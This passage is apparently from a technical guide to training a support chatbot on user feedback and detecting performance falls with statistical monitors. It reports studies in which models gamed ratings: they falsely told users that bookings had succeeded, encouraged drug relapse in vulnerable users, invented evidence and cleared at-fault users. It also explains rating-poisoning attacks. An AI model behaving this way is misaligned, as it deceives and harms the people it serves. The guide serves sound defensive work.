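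Users may even reward gaming that they can see. In the live test of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest to earn hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. This version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It earned 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version trained less hard for hearts earned 9.7% more of them and lost 4% in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores.

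Even careful people miss failures that are hard to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid 35 people to check answers about long passages and 10 students to check programs, with bonuses for correct judgements. One model was trained on a reward that imitated human evaluations of its answers. It became barely more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. It had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

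For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the students checking its programs tended to write only two or three simple ones. After the model was trained, students accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often, even though they could run the code. They had ten minutes per program, and the people checking answers had three minutes. Cursor's users have longer, but a bug they find weeks later comes too late to affect a five-hour update cycle.

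In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that the assistant had distorted users' beliefs or taken over their decisions. Conversations were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and much less likely when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. The second finding is partly circular, since expressions of regret helped to identify those conversations, but the overall pattern fits the idea that people mark down harm they notice.

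A developer can at least run Composer's code, but a customer who has just been promised a refund has nothing to test.

### Vulnerable users and users who want agreement

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated how far a model can go to game user feedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on the results.

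One of the four settings closely resembles the support assistant's work. A user might ask the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In a therapy setting, the researchers varied the share of users who would approve of harmful encouragement, such as support for returning to drugs. A short description of each user made these vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Gemma-2 models with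 up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from such training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Public tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxicity mostly missed the problem, and missed it entirely when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

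The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. The researchers instructed some of them to reward harm, and nobody knows what share of real users would do the same. But the booking result requires only ordinary users who dislike bad news and cannot see the error.

Later work shows that the harm can spread beyond a small group. The models in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting could infer which users were vulnerable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model cannot infer this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The forum's community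 had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points, and training without validation-seekers left it unchanged. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had become more willing to clear everyone. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection, as clearance rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for it and by 13 for those who made no request. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it instead learned to clear at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

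The standard sycophancy and empathy tests again did not detect the change. It mostly persisted when the researchers replaced the emotional reaction with a general rating of the conversation, although that rating could still reflect the users' visible reactions. The researchers also examined six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of them cleared more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their original versions did, but these models differed from the originals in several ways at once.

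*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer replies that accept their premises, a reward model learns to reward agreement, and training amplifies it. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI gave a related explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, blaming a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a training constraint that keeps agreement with false premises from rising above its original level. For the shop, the mix of customers who leave ratings matters as much as the reward formula. If a quarter of them want to hear that they are owed a refund, the assistant may become more generous to everyone.

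### Users who set out to corrupt feedback

Some users will try to change the model on purpose. A reseller, for example, would benefit if the assistant learned to approve late returns. Researchers call this poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies could plant false claims in its next version. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. A general knowledge test showed nothing unusual.

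The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At that scale it never repeated the false claims about the animal, and even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after training on the smaller dataset. The model could already write that code both securely and insecurely, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely. An assistant that can already approve a return may be vulnerable in the same way.

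Adding honest feedback does not reliably dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. A later experiment, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), was less alarming. The attacker controlled 10% of the preference pairs and tried to make models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. This worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to prefer the planted answers in training, but often did not produce them on new prompts.

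Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so the case for those below rests on arithmetic and related research. The simplest is to limit how much each account can contribute. If an attack needs 100 ratings, a cap of five per account forces the attacker to control 20 accounts. The cap has to cover the whole training set, because under a cap of five a week, two accounts could supply 100 ratings in ten weeks. Requiring a paid order for each rating raises the attacker's costs further.

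That requirement is a form of provenance, a record of where each piece of feedback came from. Provenance helps to exclude untrusted channels, such as text copied from a web page. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies false entries in the memories of AI assistants, found that a defence based on provenance alone worked well against such channels but not where attackers and genuine users write the same kind of sentence. A dishonest customer with a real order would still meet the requirement.

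Outlier tests look for raters whose votes don't depend on the quality of what they rate. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested a method that gives such raters less weight. The data came from a system in which users rate notes added to social media posts, and the researchers replaced the votes of 1,000 to 100,000 raters with partisan, random or always-positive ones. With up to 20,000 corrupted raters, a randomly chosen honest rater received a higher weight than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time. But every rater in the test had cast at least 50 votes, and the corrupted raters did not coordinate. Most of the shop's customers will leave only one or two ratings, so the team would do better to look for clusters, such as 40 new accounts that all praise the same unusual answer.

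A team can also delay using feedback. Holding ratings for 30 days gives it time to close fraudulent accounts and compare ratings with returns and payment disputes. The delay is incompatible with Cursor's practice of training on fresh data.

Honest feedback can also mislead if someone chooses who gives it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used existing judgements of chatbot safety from 104 or 144 people, depending on the experiment, and counted only three per person, or nine in one experiment. By using people's past judgements to decide who rated what, they could make a model trained on the results flag more replies as unsafe. The increase was 63 percentage points in one experiment and between 5 and 9 in three others, though one of those three results was also consistent with no effect. Nobody lied, and every person and every item had the same number of judgements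 as before. In a second task, rating hazards in driving videos, assigning some of the work by a rule that ignored past judgements reduced the steering. A shop that surveys its customers should therefore choose them at random.

### Checking a reward before and during use

Before training, the team should list every way a conversation can end and write down what the reward gives for each. Any ending without a score is a possible escape route:

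| Unscored ending | What the assistant could learn | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call fails | To cause errors on hard requests | Count it as a failed attempt |
| An employee takes over | To hand over anything difficult | Charge for the employee's time |
| The assistant asks a question | To keep asking | Score the whole conversation once it closes |
| The customer leaves | To wear people down | Check the order record later |

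The charge for a handover works like Tab's threshold. If a failure costs $4 and a handover costs $3, the assistant does best by handing over only when its chance of failing is above 75%.

The team can also score replies that it knows to be bad, such as false promises of a refund. *Bait* (2026) uses this as a defence for services that let customers supply their own reward function. It mixes known harmful answers with the model's own and compares their average rewards. If the harmful answers score at least as high as the model's, the method penalises learning from that group of answers.

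During training, the team should track the assistant's reward and how often it does particular things. For the shop, these could include asking questions, handing over conversations, promising refunds and saying goodbye early. Cursor monitored Composer 2 this way and found it writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, or using the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor separately tested whether the model handled ambiguous requests well and left code alone when it should. If the assistant normally asks a question in 20% of conversations, a sample of 500 conversations measures that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, enough to notice a rise to 25%.

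Averages can hide harm to a small group, as with the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' study. If the assistant made false promises in half of its conversations with 2% of the shop's customers, that would be 500 conversations a week but only 1% of the total. The team should compare rates across groups, such as new customers and people writing in a second language, and read conversations from each group.

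Finally, at least one measure of real success should stay out of training. If the payment record is already part of the reward, the specialists' random audit can be that measure. The team must not use the held-out measure to pick the best of many candidates either, because repeatedly selecting on a measure also optimises for it. If reward keeps rising while the audited success rate stays flat or falls, the team should stop training and read the highest-scoring conversations.

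## Detecting a real fall in performance

The measured failure rate varies from day to day even if nothing about the assistant changes. If its true failure rate is 10% and specialists audit 200 random conversations a day, they will find between 12 and 28 failures (6% to 14%) on most days. An alarm has to distinguish a real rise from this noise before the rise costs the shop much money. A rise to 12% costs it an extra $4,000 a week.

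### Inputs, outputs and errors

A team can monitor inputs (what customers ask), outputs (what the assistant replies) or errors (which conversations failed). Inputs and outputs are easy to monitor because every conversation has them. To monitor errors, the team needs a label for each conversation it checks, meaning a trustworthy verdict on whether that conversation failed.

Changes in the inputs are a poor reason to retrain. Suppose, as before, that 40,000 tracking conversations a week fail 5% of the time and 10,000 refund conversations fail 30% of the time. After Christmas, 2,000 conversations a week move from tracking to refunds. A statistical test on the inputs would almost certainly detect this, because the refund share rises from 20% to 24%, about 22 times the typical chance fluctuation. But the overall failure rate rises only to 11%, which is within the shop's tolerance, and the assistant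 is no worse at either topic. Retraining might improve how it handles refunds, but it might have done so before Christmas too.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that such tests ignore the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives a simple example of a harmless shift. The data fall into two clearly separated classes, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A model that could tell the classes apart before the change can still do so afterwards.

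Input tests also miss some harmful shifts. When the shop cut its returns period, customers kept asking the same questions, but the right answers changed.

A change in outputs can give an early warning, as when Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits. But a jump in refund promises could mean that the assistant is making false promises or that the shop has sold a faulty batch of kettles. Only errors show whether performance has fallen, so changes in inputs and outputs are most useful for deciding which conversations to audit.

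### How many labels, and how often to look

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 10%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm (the test's power) if the rate is 12%. For a one-sided test, the number of labelled conversations it needs is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.12 × 0.88)) / 0.02)² ≈ 1,470

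The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The team raises the alarm if more than about 11.3% of the sample failed. At 200 audits a day, collecting the sample takes just over a week. The sample costs about $4,900, which is more than the rise costs in that week, so the audit pays for itself only if the rise would otherwise have lasted longer. Larger falls are much cheaper to detect. Detecting a rise to 20% takes only about 69 conversations.

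Most teams check their figures every day, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests a separate sample at the 5% significance level each day for 30 days and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Using overlapping samples doesn't solve this. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a 5% test on a rolling window with every new observation, and it gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

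Dividing the 5% among the 30 tests limits false alarms but makes each test less likely to detect a real fall. The daily limit would rise from about 27 failures to about 33, while a true failure rate of 12% produces only 24 on an average day. The team needs a method that adds up evidence across days.

### CUSUM and ADWIN

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has done this in factories since the 1950s. The team chooses a reference value halfway between the result it expects and the result it wants to detect. With 200 audits a day, it expects 20 failures at a 10% rate and 24 at a 12% rate, so the reference value is 22. Each day it updates a running total, S:

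S = max(0, previous S + today's failures − 22)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, here 20. At a failure rate of 10%, S falls by two points on an average day and stays near zero, while at 12% it rises by two points on an average day.

| Day | Failures in 200 audits | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 23 | 4 |
| 4 | 27 | 9 |
| 5 | 24 | 11 |
| 6 | 28 | 17 |
| 7 | 26 | 21 (alarm) |

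None of these days is remarkable alone, since even 28 failures is within the normal range.

SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing the reference value and the limit by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. This number should be high when nothing is wrong and low after a real shift. By a standard approximation, a limit of 20 gives the shop more than a year between false alarms on average. A rise to 12% sets off the alarm after about ten days, and a jump to 20% after one or two. The Page–Hinkley test is similar but compares each result with the average so far instead of a fixed target.

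CUSUM works best when the team knows the normal failure rate and the size of rise it cares about. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a method, ADWIN, that needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results, here 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and repeats three steps as new results arrive:

1. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many possible points.
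2. Compare the failure rates of the two parts.
3. If the difference at any split exceeds a threshold, report a change and drop the oldest results until no such split remains.

The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold is:

√((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ′ is the accepted false-alarm level divided by the natural logarithm of the window's length. If the two parts contain n₀ and n₁ results, then 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, so the threshold is higher when either part is small.

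With 20,000 earlier results at a 10% failure rate and a 5% false-alarm level, ADWIN would typically report a jump to 20% after about 180 new results, or one day. A rise to 12% would take about 3,750 results, or 19 days, to detect, nearly twice as long as with CUSUM. ADWIN is slower because it looks for a change of any size at any time. It also reports improvements, and once it has dropped the older results, a 12% failure rate becomes its baseline.

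### Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts

The CUSUM above treats the original failure rate as exactly 10%, although the team only estimated it from a sample. It also makes false alarms rare without limiting the chance of ever having one. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test deals with both problems. They call the average loss the risk. If each failed conversation has a loss of 1 and each successful one a loss of 0, the risk is simply the failure rate. The test works as follows:

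1. Before release, estimate the original risk from a labelled sample and calculate an upper confidence bound, U. The chance that the true original risk lies above U must be at most 2.5%.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points.
3. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound, L, on the current risk. The chance that L *ever* rises above the true current risk must be at most 2.5%.
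4. Sound the alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever having one is at most 5%, however often the team checks. This guarantee requires L to be time-uniform, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a single check, on a sample whose size the team fixed in advance.

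One way to build a time-uniform bound is to imagine a gambler who tries to disprove a claim, such as "the failure rate is at most 12%". The gambler starts with $1 and, before each audited conversation, bets that it will be a failure. With moderate stakes, a failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.66 and a success multiplies it by 0.91. If the true rate is exactly 12%, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.66 + 0.88 × 0.91 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject the claim whenever the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of error. To find the lower bound, the team runs the same game against every possible failure rate and takes the smallest one that the gambler has not disproved.

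Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow the shop to use a fixed limit of 12% instead of U plus a tolerance. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 116 conversations, which is less than a day's audits. If it rises to 13%, the gambler needs about 6,500 conversations, or 32 days, even with the best possible stakes. At exactly 12%, the alarm should rarely sound, because the shop has defined that rate as tolerable. The test is therefore good for establishing that a fall is harmful, but CUSUM is better for noticing a small fall.

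A small release sample makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 labelled examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper bound was about 2.5 points above the estimate. The same margin would put the shop's alarm line at 10 + 2.5 + 2 = 14.5%, so the test would not detect a rise to 13%. Four times as many examples would roughly halve the margin.

In one experiment, a model trained on clean handwritten digits had to read distorted ones, and a 10-point rise in errors counted as harmful. Only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. In another experiment, a model had to name a set of possible labels for each photo, and the set had to include the right label at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. In a further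 test, an existing method that looks for any departure from stable conditions reacted in much the same way to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one.

When the failure rate changes over time, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a rise. If the assistant fails 10% of the time for 100 days and 15% of the time after that, the average takes another 67 days to pass 12%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a set of bounds that starts from the first observation with another that starts from the latest and works backwards, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. This method allows an occasional false alarm, perhaps one in every thousand steps, in return for detecting real changes sooner.

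A simpler remedy is to restart the test each month. With twelve restarts at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year could be up to 46%. Setting each month's level at 0.4% keeps the yearly probability below 5%, but the gambler then has to reach $250 instead of $20, which takes about 84% longer.

### Monitoring with few or no labels

An automated grader can reduce the number of audits a team needs, even if it is inaccurate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the grader to many unlabelled cases and corrects its result with a few labelled ones. Suppose the grader marks 8% of 3,000 unaudited conversations as failures. On 200 audited conversations, it marks 7% as failures and the specialists mark 11%. The estimated failure rate is then 8% + (11% − 7%) = 12%. The correction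 removes the grader's average bias, so the limit on false alarms holds for any grader. With a better grader, the estimate is less noisy and the alarm comes sooner.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. When a language model began to receive questions it could not answer, its true risk passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the labelled cases. Their adaptive version raised it at step 450 with the strongest grader and at step 509 with the weakest. These gains are modest, and the settings allowed false alarms in up to 25% of runs, far more than the shop would accept.

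For some conventional models, the labels that show whether a prediction was right take months to arrive. A lender, for instance, has to wait to see whether a borrower repays. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict which cases the main model gets wrong, then monitors the share of cases with a high predicted error. The second model only needs to separate likely errors from unlikely ones, not predict the size of each error. The method's guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model will not wrongly flag more cases in use than it did in testing.

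Amoukou and colleagues trained income predictors on 2014 census data from one US state and applied them to data from other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures how often their predictions differ from the main prediction. The method raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high. On hospital records, a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the method correctly gave few alarms. On a heart-disease dataset where the model did get worse, the method detected the fall 38% of the time with 10 cases, 25%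 with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs.

Without labels, neither method would have detected the shop's new returns period, because the conversations looked the same as before. A team can use these methods to decide when to audit, but not as a substitute for the audit.

### Open-ended answers and unreliable graders

A support reply can fail in many ways, and few conversations come with a verdict. The team therefore has to combine several imperfect measures.

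A company can replay fixed test prompts on a schedule. For example, it might store 300 customer requests with agreed answers and run them every night. Because the requests stay the same, a fall in the score cannot come from a change in what customers ask. It may mean that a supplier has updated the model or that someone has broken the search through help articles. But the prompts will not cover new products, and somebody has to correct the stored answers after a policy change. The prompts and answers must also stay out of training, like any held-out measure.

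Complaint rates cover every conversation. If 60% of failures lead to a second contact within a week, and successes lead to none, a rise in failures from 10% to 12% raises the rate of second contacts from 6% to 7.2%. With 50,000 conversations a week, that increase is about 11 times the typical chance fluctuation, so it is obvious once the week allowed for second contacts has passed. But a strike at the delivery company could produce the same rise. A random audit is slower and costs more, but it can show whether the assistant was at fault.

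The judgement of automated graders can drift. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a grader can come to agree less with people even if nobody changes it, because the cases it judges change. The grader itself may also change if it is a model that another company runs.

To detect a changed grader, Li uses anchors, which are fixed items with human labels that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. The assistant can't affect the scores on these items, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader must have changed. When the anchors and the main monitor both raise an alarm within a set interval, the team attributes the alarms to the grader.

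In Li's tests, replacing one version of Gemini with another as the grader set off the anchor alarm in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed the change to the system. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley test detected the same change only 8% of the time. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify, because it also lowered the scores in the main monitor. The method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another, where scores changed more. The team needs to score the anchors often enough for the anchor alarm to go off before the main alarm misleads them. If the grader and the system change together, the method identifies only the grader as the cause, so the team should audit the system as well.

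A team needs fresh human labels to detect the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, because anchors never change with the traffic and so cannot reveal it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitored the graders that check its short explanations of why it recommends a show. People rated about 300 new explanations each week. If a grader's agreement with them fell below a set threshold, the drop triggered a revision of the grader's instructions, which a person had to review. Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the model writing them has become worse. That conclusion is safe only if the human ratings show that the grader has not become stricter.

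### What averages hide

Harm to a small group is also slow to show up in an overall test. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers write in Spanish, and the assistant's failure rate with them doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 10.5%. Detecting that rise with the same test at the 5% level and 80% power would take about 22,600 labelled conversations, or 113 days. If the team tests the Spanish conversations separately, it needs 69 of them, which its random audits will supply in a week. In Li's simulations of a mild fall confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when the strong grader scored 30% of items, but a monitor that tested each topic separately could.

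Each extra group tested adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 64% if the tests are independent. The team can divide the 5% among the groups, as Li does, and test only groups where it has a reason to expect a fall in performance.

Random audits can easily miss rare but severe failures. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 10,000, or five times a week. A week of 1,400 random audits will usually find no leaks, and the team could then be only 95% confident that there were fewer than about 107 among the week's 50,000 conversations. The team should search every conversation for addresses that don't belong to the customer's account, and treat a single confirmed leak as a trigger.

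Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works with losses that give some errors more weight, as long as there is a maximum loss. This suits moderately serious failures, such as refunding the wrong amount. But if a leak counts as much as 100 ordinary failures, the average loss would depend on whether the sample happened to include one or two leaks.

### Setting the thresholds

The evidence a team needs before acting should depend on what a mistake would cost. For the support assistant, the thresholds could be:

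| Action | Trigger | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | CUSUM passes 20, a group passes its own limit, or second contacts or test-prompt scores change sharply | A few hours of staff time |
| Pause learning | The monthly test shows a failure rate above 12%, or the grader's scores on the anchors move | Delayed improvements |
| Roll back | The monthly test shows a failure rate above 15% and the rise followed a release, or a new version leaks customer data | Good changes made since the earlier version |

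Pausing learning does little harm because customers keep the version they already have. It makes sense even if the assistant is working well but the grader has changed, since a faulty grader will select bad lessons. A rollback needs stronger evidence and helps only if a release caused the fall. If the assistant is wrong because the returns period has changed, for example, an earlier version would give the old period too.

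The stricter limit for a rollback causes little delay when performance falls sharply. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the monthly test at the 0.4% level typically passes the 12% limit after about a day and the 15% limit after about three days.

People start to ignore alarms when there are too many, and Nguyen and colleagues warn of this alert fatigue when a monitor uses small samples. After an alarm, the team can reset CUSUM to zero and block further alarms at the same level for a week, which is roughly how long it takes to see whether a fix has worked at 200 audits a day. Alarms at a higher level should still get through during that week, and an alarm for a confirmed leak should get through at any time.

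## Finding the cause and deciding whether to retrain

After an alarm, the team knows that failures have risen but not why. Suppose the support assistant's failure rate has gone from 10% to 12%, or 1,000 more failures a week. Two different changes could each produce this increase. The assistant may handle each topic as well as before, but customers now bring 14,000 refund conversations a week instead of 10,000. Or the mix of topics may be the same, but the failure rate on refunds has risen from 30% to 40%. The assistant has become worse only in the second case, and even then the cause may not be the model's weights.

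### From an alarm to a cause

The team should first confirm the rise with fresh labels from conversations audited after the alarm. Alarms are partly set off by chance, so the days that trigger them exaggerate the problem, and later audits give a fairer estimate. A second specialist should also re-mark some older conversations, in case the specialists have become stricter.

Next, the team replays old inputs, such as the 300 stored requests from its nightly test. If the assistant's answers are worse than before, something inside the system has changed. If they are the same, the change is outside the system, and someone has to check whether the answers are still right under current policy.

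Replaying the same requests makes small changes easier to see. A rise from 30 failures to 40 between two unrelated samples of 300 requests could easily be due to chance. But suppose the same 300 requests are replayed, and 12 that had succeeded now fail while 2 that had failed now succeed. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some results will always flip, but without a real change they flip in both directions about equally often. Chance would produce at least 12 new failures among 14 flips less than 1% of the time.

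The team then compares slices, which are subsets of conversations that share a property such as topic, language, software version, server or time of day. Next, it reads the failures. In 1,000 audited conversations the team will find about 120 failures, but about 100 of them would have happened anyway, so the most common type may be an old one. The team should therefore sort failures from before and after the rise by type and look for the type that has grown. If wrong answers about the returns period have gone from 3 to 24 per 1,000 conversations, they account for the whole increase.

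The team can test this suspected cause by correcting only the help article in a copy of the system, then rerunning the 24 conversations along with some unrelated failures. If most of the 24 now succeed and the unrelated ones still fail, the article was the cause.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Cheapest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software or hardware that serves the model | Old requests fail on some servers or at some times | Redirect traffic, or undo the faulty deployment |
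| Altered prompt or tool | Old requests fail everywhere from one date | Restore the prompt or repair the tool |
| Changed users | Each topic fails as often as before, but hard topics are more common | Often none; otherwise staff take the hardest requests |
| Changed facts | Old requests get the same answers, which are now wrong | Correct the document |
| Faulty reward | A habit grows from one trained version to the next | Stop training on the reward, return to an earlier version and correct the reward |

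Broken data can look like any of these. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a real change in the right answers from corruption, where an upstream fault alters the inputs. Training on corrupted inputs is a mistake because the relation the model should learn between inputs and answers has not changed. If the shop's order system sent blank delivery dates for a week, an assistant trained on that week's data might learn to answer without them.

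### OpenAI's goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. User complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check, and a safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked for it to include the word. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

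Mentions of goblins rose more with GPT-5.4, and comparing slices of responses pointed to the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But mentions had grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

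That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from answers written without them. OpenAI found that the habit grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The reward favoured answers that happened to contain a goblin, so the model wrote more of them, and some became examples for later fine-tuning, which could spread the habit further. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation, but a training run without the reward would have been a more direct test.

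OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality alone would have left the cause in place. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit and published a command that removes the instruction.

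### Falls that retraining would not have fixed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the reports to three bugs in the systems that served the models.

The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a much longer context window. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this more common, and two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests. A user who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. The second bug, a wrong setting on one type of chip, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a fault in the compiler for those chips, sometimes made the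 model lose its most probable next token. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes. Retraining would have been expensive and would have left all three bugs in place. Training on conversations from those weeks could also have harmed the model, because they contained corrupted answers that the weights alone would not have produced.

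The bugs were hard to find partly because each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic's tests missed the problem because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Random audits would not have helped much either. If 0.8% of the shop's conversations went to a faulty server, the audits would pick up only about 11 of them a week. A team that had logged which server handled each conversation could deliberately audit more from the faulty one.

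Anthropic had similar trouble again in the spring of 2026, this time with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7.
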